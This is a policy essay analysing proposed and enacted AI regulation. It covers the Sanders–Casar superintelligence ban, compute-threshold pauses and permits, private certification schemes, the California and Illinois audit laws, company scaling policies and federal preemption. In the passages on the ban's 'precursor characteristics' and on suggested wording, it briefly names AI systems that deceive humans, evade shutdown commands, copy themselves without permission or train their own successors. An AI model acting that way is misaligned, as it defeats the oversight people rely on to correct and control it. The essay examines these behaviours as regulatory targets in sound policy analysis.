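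The words "without permission" solve this problem, but they describe an event rather than a property of the model. A ban could forbid people to run a model in a way that lets it copy itself onto computers without the owners' permission. Developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, so a law that banned the ability itself could hardly punish them for training the model, though it could require them to contain it.

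A ban on pursuing a research aim is easiest to enforce if the aim requires a step that nothing else requires. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman's womb, but scientists could still clone cells for research under licence. A clinic can't take that step by accident. Nobody has identified a similar step on the way to superintelligence. The training run that produced it might look much like the run before, and the developers might not learn what they had made until they tested it.

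A legislature that can't describe the danger may be tempted to ban an input instead. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws protecting the public from AI. Data centres serve hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that he also wanted new centres to use union labour, receive no subsidies and not raise household electricity bills. Whatever their merits, these conditions direct an outcome and don't make AI models safer.

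### What the superintelligence bill would forbid

Sanders's later bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, aims much more directly at the danger. He announced it on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported a similar bill in Britain.

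Press accounts give two definitions of superintelligence because the sponsors changed theirs. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

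The change from "match" to "exceed" could determine whether an existing product is banned. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the first summary, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence, AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, the first definition would arguably have banned Astra on its launch day. The second would leave it lawful unless a court found that it already exceeded people in most domains.

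The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to deceive humans, self-modify and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, adds evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and repeated self-improvement, and reports that the ban would cover developing, deploying, owning or funding such systems.

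People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, this penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people acting outside any company. HK01 reports that employees who make no decisions would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors' own summary compares these penalties with those for nuclear weapons, although Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes the comparison to press coverage.

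Neither version left committee in 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants Democrats to make the bill a priority on their first day in control of both chambers. The bill would still need either the signature of President Trump, who opposes such limits, or enough votes to override his veto.

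### The pause and the permits

The bill combines the permanent ban with a temporary pause and a permit system, which resemble a framework rule much less than the ban does. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. During the pause, The Standard reports, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Taken literally, this would stop a company from repairing a fault that let its model help with weapons.

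The bill's pause is temporary only if officials act. Scientists asked for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in July 1974 and met seven months later to decide what should replace it. A president who opposed the department or disliked the companies could prolong the bill's pause for years by leaving posts empty. If the department took about four years to write its rules, as agencies often do, training methods could improve enough to give models below the line a dangerous capability. The pause would slow that improvement, since companies find better methods partly through large training runs, but it probably would not stop it.

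After the pause, companies would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Roll Call adds that they would submit plans to the department before development, and Tom's Guide reports that they would need authorisation both to develop and to distribute covered models. Either way, this is licensing, and it would cover many ordinary models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 37 new models a year above 10^25 until the end of 2028. A new department could probably review that many, but companies alter their models almost every week. If every alteration needed approval, companies would file about 5,000 applications a year for 100 models.

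The secretary of the department would adjust the compute line every year. Since training a model above the line without permission could be a crime, the secretary could in effect change what is criminal. American law already allows something similar for drugs. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the Attorney General's power to ban a drug temporarily, because Congress had set criteria for using that power. S. 2938, the Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI, is more cautious. Congress would have to approve any new definition of an advanced system, according to the bill-summary site Congress Docket. Annual adjustment would keep the line more current, but a secretary could also raise it until only one disliked company's next model was above it, or lower it until universities needed permits.

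The permits would direct outcomes, because an official would decide which general-purpose models people may use. The case for them depends on the emergency that Sanders describes, so the permits should end when the emergency does.

### Three calls for a ban

Well-known scientists have put their names to three other proposals, which differ in how much they would forbid.

| | Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Scientists' warning on mirror life (December 2024) |
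|---|---|---|---|
| What it would forbid | Whatever governments agree on; examples include AI control of nuclear launches, AI that poses as a person, and systems that copy themselves without authorisation | Developing superintelligence | Creating mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, and research with that goal |
| Kind of ban | Acts and properties | A line of research | A line of research with a recognisable product |
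| What it leaves open | Everything that governments do not list | All AI short of superintelligence | Mirror-image molecules, including medicines |
| When it would end | Governments would decide | After scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" | If compelling evidence showed that the organisms were not extraordinarily dangerous |

The Global Call, launched during the United Nations General Assembly, asked governments to agree on limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its examples need to be judged separately. A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch covers a specific act, applies equally to every nuclear power and affects almost nothing else. A ban on AI systems that humans cannot immediately switch off depends on a property of the system, so it would require tests for that property.

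The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence with a short preamble. The preamble describes systems that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That is a narrower target than the bill's "most domains", because a system could exceed people in most fields and still do badly in the rest. The statement's condition of public buy-in fits poorly with a framework rule, since Postrel would not want inventors to wait until a majority liked their inventions. Supporters can reply that everybody would bear the risk, so everybody should have a say. But a poll taken after a frightening film would be a poor measure of public agreement.

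The warning on mirror life, which 38 scientists published in the journal *Science*, is the most exact. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA twists to the right. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The scientists feared it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought building one would take at least another decade. One of them, Kate Adamala, had worked towards a mirror cell and stopped.

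### One option fewer

A ban on creating mirror bacteria is the best argument that a narrow ban can be a framework rule. Someone who obeys it can still make mirror-image medicines, study ordinary bacteria, found a company or work on problems that biologists have not yet thought of. Officials do not decide which projects or laboratories succeed, and new laboratories are as free as old ones. The ban resembles Hayek's example of prohibiting a poison, which leaves producers free to use any other method. Requiring a licence for all synthetic biology might also prevent a disaster from mirror bacteria, but everyone in the field would then need permission to work.

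A ban can also help people keep commitments they would like to make. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year while neither builds superintelligence. If one goes ahead alone, it earns $15 billion and its rival earns $3 billion. If both go ahead, each earns $8 billion and everyone faces the danger. Each company earns $5 billion more by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both do, and both end up poorer than if they had held back. A ban with an expected penalty above $5 billion a year makes holding back more profitable, so both companies keep earning $10 billion.

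This helps explain why some people in the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But a ban would also prevent the good outcome, in which superintelligence might cure many diseases. Less would be lost by banning mirror bacteria, which have few uses that mirror molecules don't already serve.

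The example of the two companies assumes that the law binds both. Casar acknowledged that critics, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. Until other countries joined, American companies would be giving up the $15 billion without assurance that their foreign rivals would hold back.

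### A ban on a forecast

Developers would have to predict a model's abilities to know whether they may start training it. They can count a training run's operations beforehand, but the bill's definition depends on how the finished system compares with people. It is also unclear which people, which matters because a model might beat the average adult in most fields but the best specialist in very few.

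Whether a model outperforms people in "most domains" depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose officials list ten domains, and a model outperforms people in four of them, including mathematics. If the officials then split mathematics into algebra, geometry, statistics and number theory, and the model leads in all four, it leads in seven domains out of thirteen. It would now count as a superintelligence, though its abilities haven't changed.

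The other half of the definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is better in that it specifies a harm. But nobody can test this ability directly, and it depends on the defences around the model as well as the model itself. A system that could take over a poorly protected government might fail against a well-protected one. The list of precursors is flawed because it includes abilities that are common and often harmless. Any model that can bluff at poker or write a villain's lies has some capacity to deceive humans.

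These uncertainties matter more in a criminal law. A person is reckless, roughly, if he knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and ignores it. A jury would therefore have to decide which forecasts a researcher should have believed. Montana's supreme court found "reasonable and prudent" too vague for speeding tickets, and a violation under this definition would carry 20 years in prison. Cautious researchers would avoid projects well within the law, including some that Casar presumably wants when he mentions medical breakthroughs.

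### How much inspection a ban needs

The bill's severe penalties make more sense given how hard violations would be to detect. If a company would gain G by secretly breaking the ban and lose L if caught, breaking it pays unless the chance of detection is greater than G/(G + L). Suppose G is $1 trillion and a company that is caught loses everything. A company worth $500 billion then has a reason to obey if the chance of detection exceeds two-thirds, while one worth $5 billion has a reason only if it exceeds 99.5%. Prison reduces this difference, because a founder with little money can still lose his freedom. For small companies, though, enforcement has to rely mostly on inspection.

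At first, officials enforcing a ban might have few sites to inspect. If superintelligence required 10^26 operations, a developer would need about 24,000 of the leading chips of 2022 running for four months, assuming that each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Officials could find a building that size from its electricity use. If efficiency tripled each year, after five years about a hundred such chips could do the work in the same time. They would cost a few million dollars and fit in an office. Officials enforcing a permanent ban would then have to watch universities, small companies and people who rent computers, and might eventually need something like Bostrom's worldwide surveillance. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would need 10^26 operations or a thousand times more, so this could happen soon or much later.

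The ban on owning such systems that HK01 describes would extend enforcement to people who had already downloaded a model. If officials decided that the model had a forbidden trait, thousands of people would own it illegally, and officials would have to search for the copies.

### When the ban is a mistake

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land to prevent sonic booms, but the rule limited speed rather than noise. Engineers later learned to shape an aircraft so that people below would hear a soft thump, but manufacturers had little reason to build one for overland routes, where the ban applied however quiet the aircraft was. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban and adopt a noise standard.

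A ban on superintelligence could outlast its reasons in the same way, because it would prevent the work that might show it to be unnecessary. The NIH was able to relax its guidelines on recombinant DNA because scientists had continued some of the experiments. Landes points out that only another act of Congress could undo the permanent ban. That is true of most laws, and it is why people could rely on the ban. But legislators who repealed it would be blamed if something went wrong, while those who kept it would not be blamed for medicines that were never invented as a result.

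Defenders of the ban can reply that an irrecoverable disaster is harder to undo than a mistaken law. This is convincing for mirror bacteria, where the mechanism of harm is fairly clear and a ban would sacrifice little. For superintelligence, the mechanism is disputed and the benefits lost could be enormous, so the argument supports a ban only if it prohibits little beyond what is dangerous.

### Wording that would change the verdict

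As its sponsors describe it, the permanent ban has some features of a framework rule. It applies to any "person or entity", whatever their business, and gives nobody a permit to build superintelligence. It fails mainly on its definition. Several changes would bring it much closer to a framework rule:

1. *Forbid a recognisable act.* Casar wants to stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans. A law could forbid anyone to let an AI system train a more capable successor unless a person has approved that run. Developers would know when they were about to break it, and records of training runs would provide evidence.
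2. *Replace capacities with conduct.* Instead of banning models that can deceive humans, Congress could forbid the release of a model that has evaded a shutdown command or hidden copies of itself, until the developer has fixed the fault.
3. *Compare weapons help with what people can already do.* A model would count only if it gave a novice substantially more help than published textbooks and a search engine. Otherwise a chemistry tutor might qualify.
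4. *Include the government.* Unlike the New York and Illinois laws, the bill should state that it binds public bodies, including the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.
5. *Keep a way to discover mistakes.* Congress could permit experiments on small, contained systems, and require an independent report on the evidence every few years.

The first change has a drawback: a person might approve a run without understanding it, and a company could still build a superintelligence with people doing all the research. Sanders and Casar want to limit ability itself because they doubt that anyone could control a system cleverer than its makers. If they are right, a ban on particular acts would be too narrow. Congress could instead keep a limit on ability but define it through published tests, set somewhat below the level it feared. An agency could update the tests with public notice, and a developer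 who had passed them before training further would have a defence against the criminal charge. This would ban some harmless systems, but researchers could find out where the limit was without waiting for a jury's verdict.

The permits need different changes. A fixed end date, such as one year unless Congress renewed it, would keep the pause from depending on a president's appointments, and an exception for repairs would let companies fix dangerous faults. The permit system would still be a licensing system afterwards. It would be closer to a framework rule if the compute threshold only triggered testing and the department had to show that a particular model was dangerous before blocking it.

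Small changes can also turn a good ban into one that directs outcomes. Scientists have argued since 2024 about whether limits should begin before mirror bacteria, at mirror-image versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. A mirror ribosome would make some medicines much cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Forbidding it would give more protection but block useful chemistry, and biologists who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about that trade. If a government instead let only one favoured institute make mirror ribosomes, the rule would protect that institute from competitors as well as the public from mirror life.

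## Judging audits, private standards and company safety policies

Even under a good ban, developers of permitted models must still work out how to keep those models safe. Postrel would leave such details to nested rules. For frontier AI, these would be private safety standards, audits that check whether companies meet them, and the companies' own safety policies. The danger is that developers will choose whichever rules burden them least.

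Competing rules tend to improve when the people who choose them are harmed by bad ones. In 1894 American fire insurers began paying for the tests of electrical equipment that grew into Underwriters Laboratories, because they would have to pay if a faulty lamp burned down a house. In the 2000s, by contrast, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose the credit-rating agencies and paid their fees, while investors took most of the losses. The agencies gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. An AI developer that picks its own safety standard is in much the same position as the banks if accidents would mainly hurt strangers, so a lax standard has to lead to losses for the developer too.

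### Ball's private regulators

In his 2025 framework, Ball uses the threat of lawsuits for this purpose:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies to write and check safety standards. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
2. A developer may ask any licensed body for certification, or do without.
3. The body publishes its standards and audits each developer once a year.
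4. While it is certified, nobody can sue the developer in tort because a customer misused its model.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws the certificate because it broke the standards.
6. The commission audits each private body from time to time and decides whether to renew its licence.
7. It can revoke the licence of a negligent body, such as one that ignores violations.

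A certified developer would pay for its own accidents and still face claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes. A developer that finds ordinary tort law less troublesome could choose not to be certified, so the scheme would also have to compete with existing law.

The commission would judge applicants only on technical ability and could not make broad rules. The private bodies would have almost complete discretion. Ball expects some to specialise, perhaps in open models or in start-ups that sell agents, and he thinks AI will make new kinds of oversight possible, such as automatically written tests. Since nobody knows yet which methods will work, he wants several bodies to try different ones. This closely resembles Postrel's principle about nested rules.

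His safeguard against a race to the bottom is that when a body loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection. Suppose a lenient body saves each client $40 million a year. Each client has a 2% chance every year of an accident that would make the body lose its licence, and losing protection would cost a client $1 billion. A developer that is the body's only client has an expected loss of $20 million a year, so it still gains. If five developers use the body, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. Each then has an expected loss of $96 million, and would do better with a strict body whose clients rarely have accidents. The safeguard therefore discourages developers from crowding into a lenient body, but on these numbers one or two could still profit from using it.

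It also depends on a commission willing to revoke licences. If one body had certified every leading developer, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits. Accounting had this problem after 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed following its conviction over the Enron scandal. More than 2,000 public companies had to find another auditor, and only four large firms remained. Three years later, prosecutors caught KPMG selling illegal tax shelters and settled for $456 million instead of trying the firm. Many observers thought this was partly because prosecutors did not want to be left with three large firms.

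The threat of a smaller penalty would be more believable. Each company on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller firms, must retain an approved adviser who vouches for it, and the advisers compete for clients. The exchange can remove an adviser's approval, but it can also impose a fine, and in 2007 it fined one adviser £250,000. Ball's commission has no intermediate penalty.

Ball offers milder versions of the protection. It could stop at $500 million of damage or a set number of deaths, or it could only presume that the developer took care, which a victim could try to disprove. The limit on damage seems worth having, since a certificate that covered a catastrophe would excuse the developer from liability for the harm that most worries its neighbours. To keep the private bodies independent, he suggests that their staff sell any shares in AI companies and that the law cap the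 proportion of staff who come from the industry.

### Making private oversight compulsory

Ball's main inspiration was a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes the current version, which Hadfield calls regulatory markets. Like Ball's proposal, it relies on competing private regulators licensed by the government, but developers would have to hire one or face penalties. The government would also decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might require that a model make it no easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. The private regulators would work out how to test for that.

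Hadfield thinks that companies and industry committees now decide how much risk is acceptable, though the public should, and that officials lack the knowledge to write technical requirements. Her scheme gives each job to the party better placed to do it. The government sets an "outcome", but this isn't an outcome-directing rule in Postrel's sense. It limits the danger a company may impose on strangers and, like a noise limit on a workshop, leaves the company free to make what it likes.

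It is hard to tell whether a private regulator has achieved the outcome. Officials can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars because the cars make millions of trips, but catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. If one regulator's clients together carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's carry 1%, the first group has a 99% chance of avoiding one for ten years and the second has a 90% chance. The government would therefore have to examine the regulators' methods. Hadfield accepts that this takes expertise, but thinks it is easier than overseeing every developer directly. She adds that rival regulators have a reason to expose one that misleads the government.

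Competition of this kind has little precedent. Hadfield's closest American example is FINRA, a federally supervised private organisation that writes rules for securities brokers and can expel them from the market. But FINRA has no competitor, and some scholars think it has come to resemble a government body. Hadfield responds to the fear of capture by arguing that a private regulator would lose its whole market if the government found that it had failed or taken bribes, whereas a captured agency usually survives. This comparison is fair only if the government would really carry out the threat, and Ball's scheme has the same weakness.

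Hadfield also proposes registration for frontier models. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data it was trained on, what tests were run and what dangers the developer knows of. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, as employers check that an applicant may legally work, so officials could halt a model by suspending its registration. Because that is a strong power, whether registration remains a framework rule depends on the grounds on which the law lets officials suspend a model and how quickly a court could review the decision. Confidential reports would not help outside critics, although Hadfield says public disclosure rules could exist alongside them.

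She would also register AI agents, much as states register companies. A registered company has an address where anyone can serve it with legal papers, so strangers can trade with it without knowing its shareholders. When an agent buys goods or signs contracts for days without supervision, the other party may not know whom to sue. De Soto's button maker could not rely on a deal that nobody would enforce, and a business dealing with an anonymous agent would have the same problem. This kind of registration would not limit what agents may do, and it would help people make lasting commitments.

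### Leicht's objections

The policy researcher Anton Leicht supports a market-driven approach to AI but doubts that Ball's scheme would work in the most dangerous cases. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, he suggests that a company about to release what it considers a world-changing system would opt out. Its leaders may expect to be so rich and powerful afterwards that a long lawsuit hardly matters, he explains in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. A private body could withdraw the company's certificate but couldn't stop the release.

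Only a government can do that, and it needs people who understand the models. Leicht fears that if private bodies handled the everyday questions, politicians would see less reason to pay for such people, and the government would be unable to act when it had to. He also points out that this would duplicate work, because officials can't identify future dangerous systems without studying current commercial ones, and the private bodies would already be studying those.

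This is a strong objection to replacing government oversight with private oversight, but a weaker one to having both, which Leicht accepts. Auditors can even add to the government's knowledge if they report to officials with the power to act, as evaluators would under the FRONTIER Act.

Secrecy is a separate difficulty. Leicht wrote in 2025 that a government that regards advanced AI as a strategic asset may say that private auditors cannot be trusted with its secrets, and exempt the companies that work with it from the standards that bind everyone else. Alternatively, Leicht wrote, it may demand expensive security from auditors, so that few new ones could enter the market and officials would in effect choose which ones did. The White House order of June 2026 already relies on a classified test to decide which models it covers, and an auditor without clearance could not check a model against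 it.

Leicht's objection about liability is that the certification scheme depends on the defects in tort law that Ball complains of. Certification attracts developers only if they fear being sued, and Ball thinks they fear it because juries are unpredictable. If a legislature made tort law clear and fair, developers would have less reason to certify. The scheme therefore works only while those defects remain, and they would still affect every technology without a similar scheme.

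That is true of Ball's version, but a certificate could be valuable under predictable law too. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused regardless of fault, an insurer might charge a certified developer less. The insurer would want the standard to be good, just as fire insurers wanted safe lamps. The reward for certification would come from lower risk rather than protection in court. This arrangement would still fail for harm too large to insure, where Leicht's point about stopping a release applies.

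### What California and Illinois enacted

California made the first attempt to turn Ball's idea into law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version of the bill, which would have given developers civil immunity for harm done by models that a private body had certified. The state's attorney general would have chosen the private bodies. The bill stalled that year in the appropriations committee.

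The bill returned in 2026 without the immunity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member state commission that would have published two levels of safety standard, one for minimum compliance and one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for all of health care, finance, transport and cybersecurity, and the proposed commission was eventually dropped. Business lobbies have an interest in weak rules, but Hayek also argued that central authorities lack the knowledge they would need.

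Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. The agency must also decide how to suspend or drop an organisation, considering factors such as conflicts of interest, misstatements and security lapses. The law therefore keeps Ball's competing private bodies and the government's power to remove a bad one.

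Senator Jerry McNerney's law drops nearly all of the legal reward for being audited. If someone sues over harm done by an AI system, an audit that met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is weaker than even Ball's mildest version, in which the court would presume that the developer had taken care. Clients also lose little when an auditing body loses its recognition, which removes Ball's safeguard against lenient bodies. No developer has to hire an auditor, and McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework, the first of its kind in the country, that takes effect on 1 January. Developers may still want a good report to show to customers and insurers, but cautious lawyers may advise against commissioning an audit because an unfavourable one could be used as evidence in court.

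Newsom signed a companion law on auditors the same day. From 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering with the state. SB 813 uses that term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must pay a yearly registration fee, may not punish employees who blow the whistle, and can be removed by the state for misconduct. This mild form of occupational licensing seems acceptable as long as the agency doesn't use it to keep out qualified newcomers.

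The final law's rules on independence are weaker than those in earlier drafts. One draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, and adds a general ban on interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. SB 813 lets a developer pay its own auditor at market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

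That proviso may not be enough. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories usually chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor has a reason to please a factory that can hire somebody else next year. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026, which the Assembly committee quotes, include public or pooled funding for evaluators for a similar reason. California could keep competition among methods but stop companies from choosing their auditors, or at least from paying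 them directly.

Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor may see whatever material the audit reasonably requires, and reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the act, any ways it did not comply, and how well its internal controls work. The attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency can read the full report, and the developer gives the public a summary.

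| | Ball | Hadfield | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes | No | Yes, if they are large |
| Who decides how safe is safe enough? | Each private body | The government | Nobody in particular; each organisation proposes its own methods | Mostly the developer, in its own plan |
| What does a good report bring? | Protection from suits over misuse | Good standing with the government | Evidence that a court may consider | Evidence of compliance with the act |

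The weakness of the Illinois law is that a developer with a feeble safety plan can pass its audit by following that plan. Under a draft federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, licensed auditors would have judged twice a year whether the plan itself was adequate. The Illinois law also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for AI. Trade associations told California's legislature that the auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". The first Illinois auditors will therefore have to develop much of the practice themselves. Postrel hoped a general law would allow this kind of experiment, but outsiders will be able to judge the results only if the published summaries describe the auditors' methods.

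### Promises that companies make to themselves

Audits in Illinois mostly check whether companies follow their own plans, so their value depends largely on what the companies promise and how easily they can change those promises. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year, and 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. For a time, companies seemed to be competing to adopt stronger safety policies.

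Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company has a serious argument for this, since a laboratory that pauses alone lets its rivals take the lead, as in the earlier example of the two companies. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones, comparing this to aircraft regulation. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

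The pledge still fails Postrel's test of a lasting and enforceable commitment. It was supposed to matter when keeping it would hurt Anthropic, but no outsider could enforce it. Under the new version, Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Publishing the policy was useful because it let critics see exactly what the company had given up.

OpenAI kept its line but released a model that had crossed it, which many readers would not have expected. Its Preparedness Framework grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. The April 2025 version said OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the Critical line for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced requests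 about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities.

So crossing the line led to public notice and restricted access but did not stop the model. That may well have been the better choice, because defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses. But OpenAI wrote the line, measured the model and judged its own safeguards. Outsiders had little besides OpenAI's account for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

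The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's exception for when it lacks a lead works similarly. Each clause is reasonable on its own, since no company wants to be the only careful one. But if every company may relax when a rival does, the least careful company can end up lowering the standard for all of them.

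State law now makes these policies partly enforceable. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the plans they publish, and a developer that materially changes its plan has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that would lose $300 million by delaying a model for a month might prefer to pay the fine, and it can avoid the fine by rewriting the plan first. The threat of a fine also encourages lawyers to keep the promises vague.

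A legislature could make companies' safety promises more durable without writing them itself. It might let a company tighten its policy at once, but require any loosening to wait six months and apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. Rivals, customers and lawmakers would have time to respond before the weaker policy took effect. Some companies would promise less at the start, so the law would also need to set minimum requirements for the worst dangers.

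### Whether Washington should override the states

State AI laws compete too. Illinois copied much of California's law and added audits. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, but whether federal law should override state laws remains one of the main disputes in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

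Lawyers call a federal rule of this sort a floor because states may go beyond it, and they call a rule that stops states from doing so a ceiling. Companies usually want a ceiling, since one model serves the whole country and the strictest state can in practice set the rule for everybody, including people who have no vote there. A developer who dislikes a state's law can escape it only by leaving that state's market, as Bluesky left Mississippi. And an engineered pandemic that began in a state with lax rules wouldn't stay inside its borders. For catastrophic harm, then, people can't easily choose between states as they do between restaurants or universities, and there is a good case for one national rule.

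State laws currently conflict less than the complaint suggests. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. Their deadlines for reporting a critical incident differ, but a company can satisfy all three by meeting the shortest that applies, which is usually 72 hours, or 24 hours in California when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These differences burden companies far less than contradictory demands would, such as one state requiring a company to publish what another required it to keep secret.

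A ceiling would also fix the rule before there is evidence to judge it. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, so Congress would have to guess now whether they will be worth the trouble. If its own threshold went out of date, no state could correct it. Overriding state laws without setting any federal rule, as in the moratorium, would be worse still as a general layer, because it would leave only ordinary contract, tort and criminal law, which applies too late to the worst dangers.

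A federal floor can be difficult to apply because it is often hard to judge whether a state rule is less strict. If federal law required confidential audits and a state required public reports, courts might take years to decide which was stricter. Congress could avoid some of this by listing the subjects it wants to settle nationally, such as the definition of a frontier developer and the form of incident reports, and leaving the rest to the states. Developers would get stable terms, and states could still try new kinds of audits.

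Ball also prefers a federal law, but one that lets many private bodies certify developers. Certifiers would then compete instead of states, which suits Postrel's principle better than fifty state laws do, because a developer can change its certifier without abandoning millions of customers. The plan works only if Congress enacts both certification and the legal protection Ball offers in return for it. The White House's March 2026 proposal to shield developers from state penalties over misuse would give them much of that protection without requiring certification.
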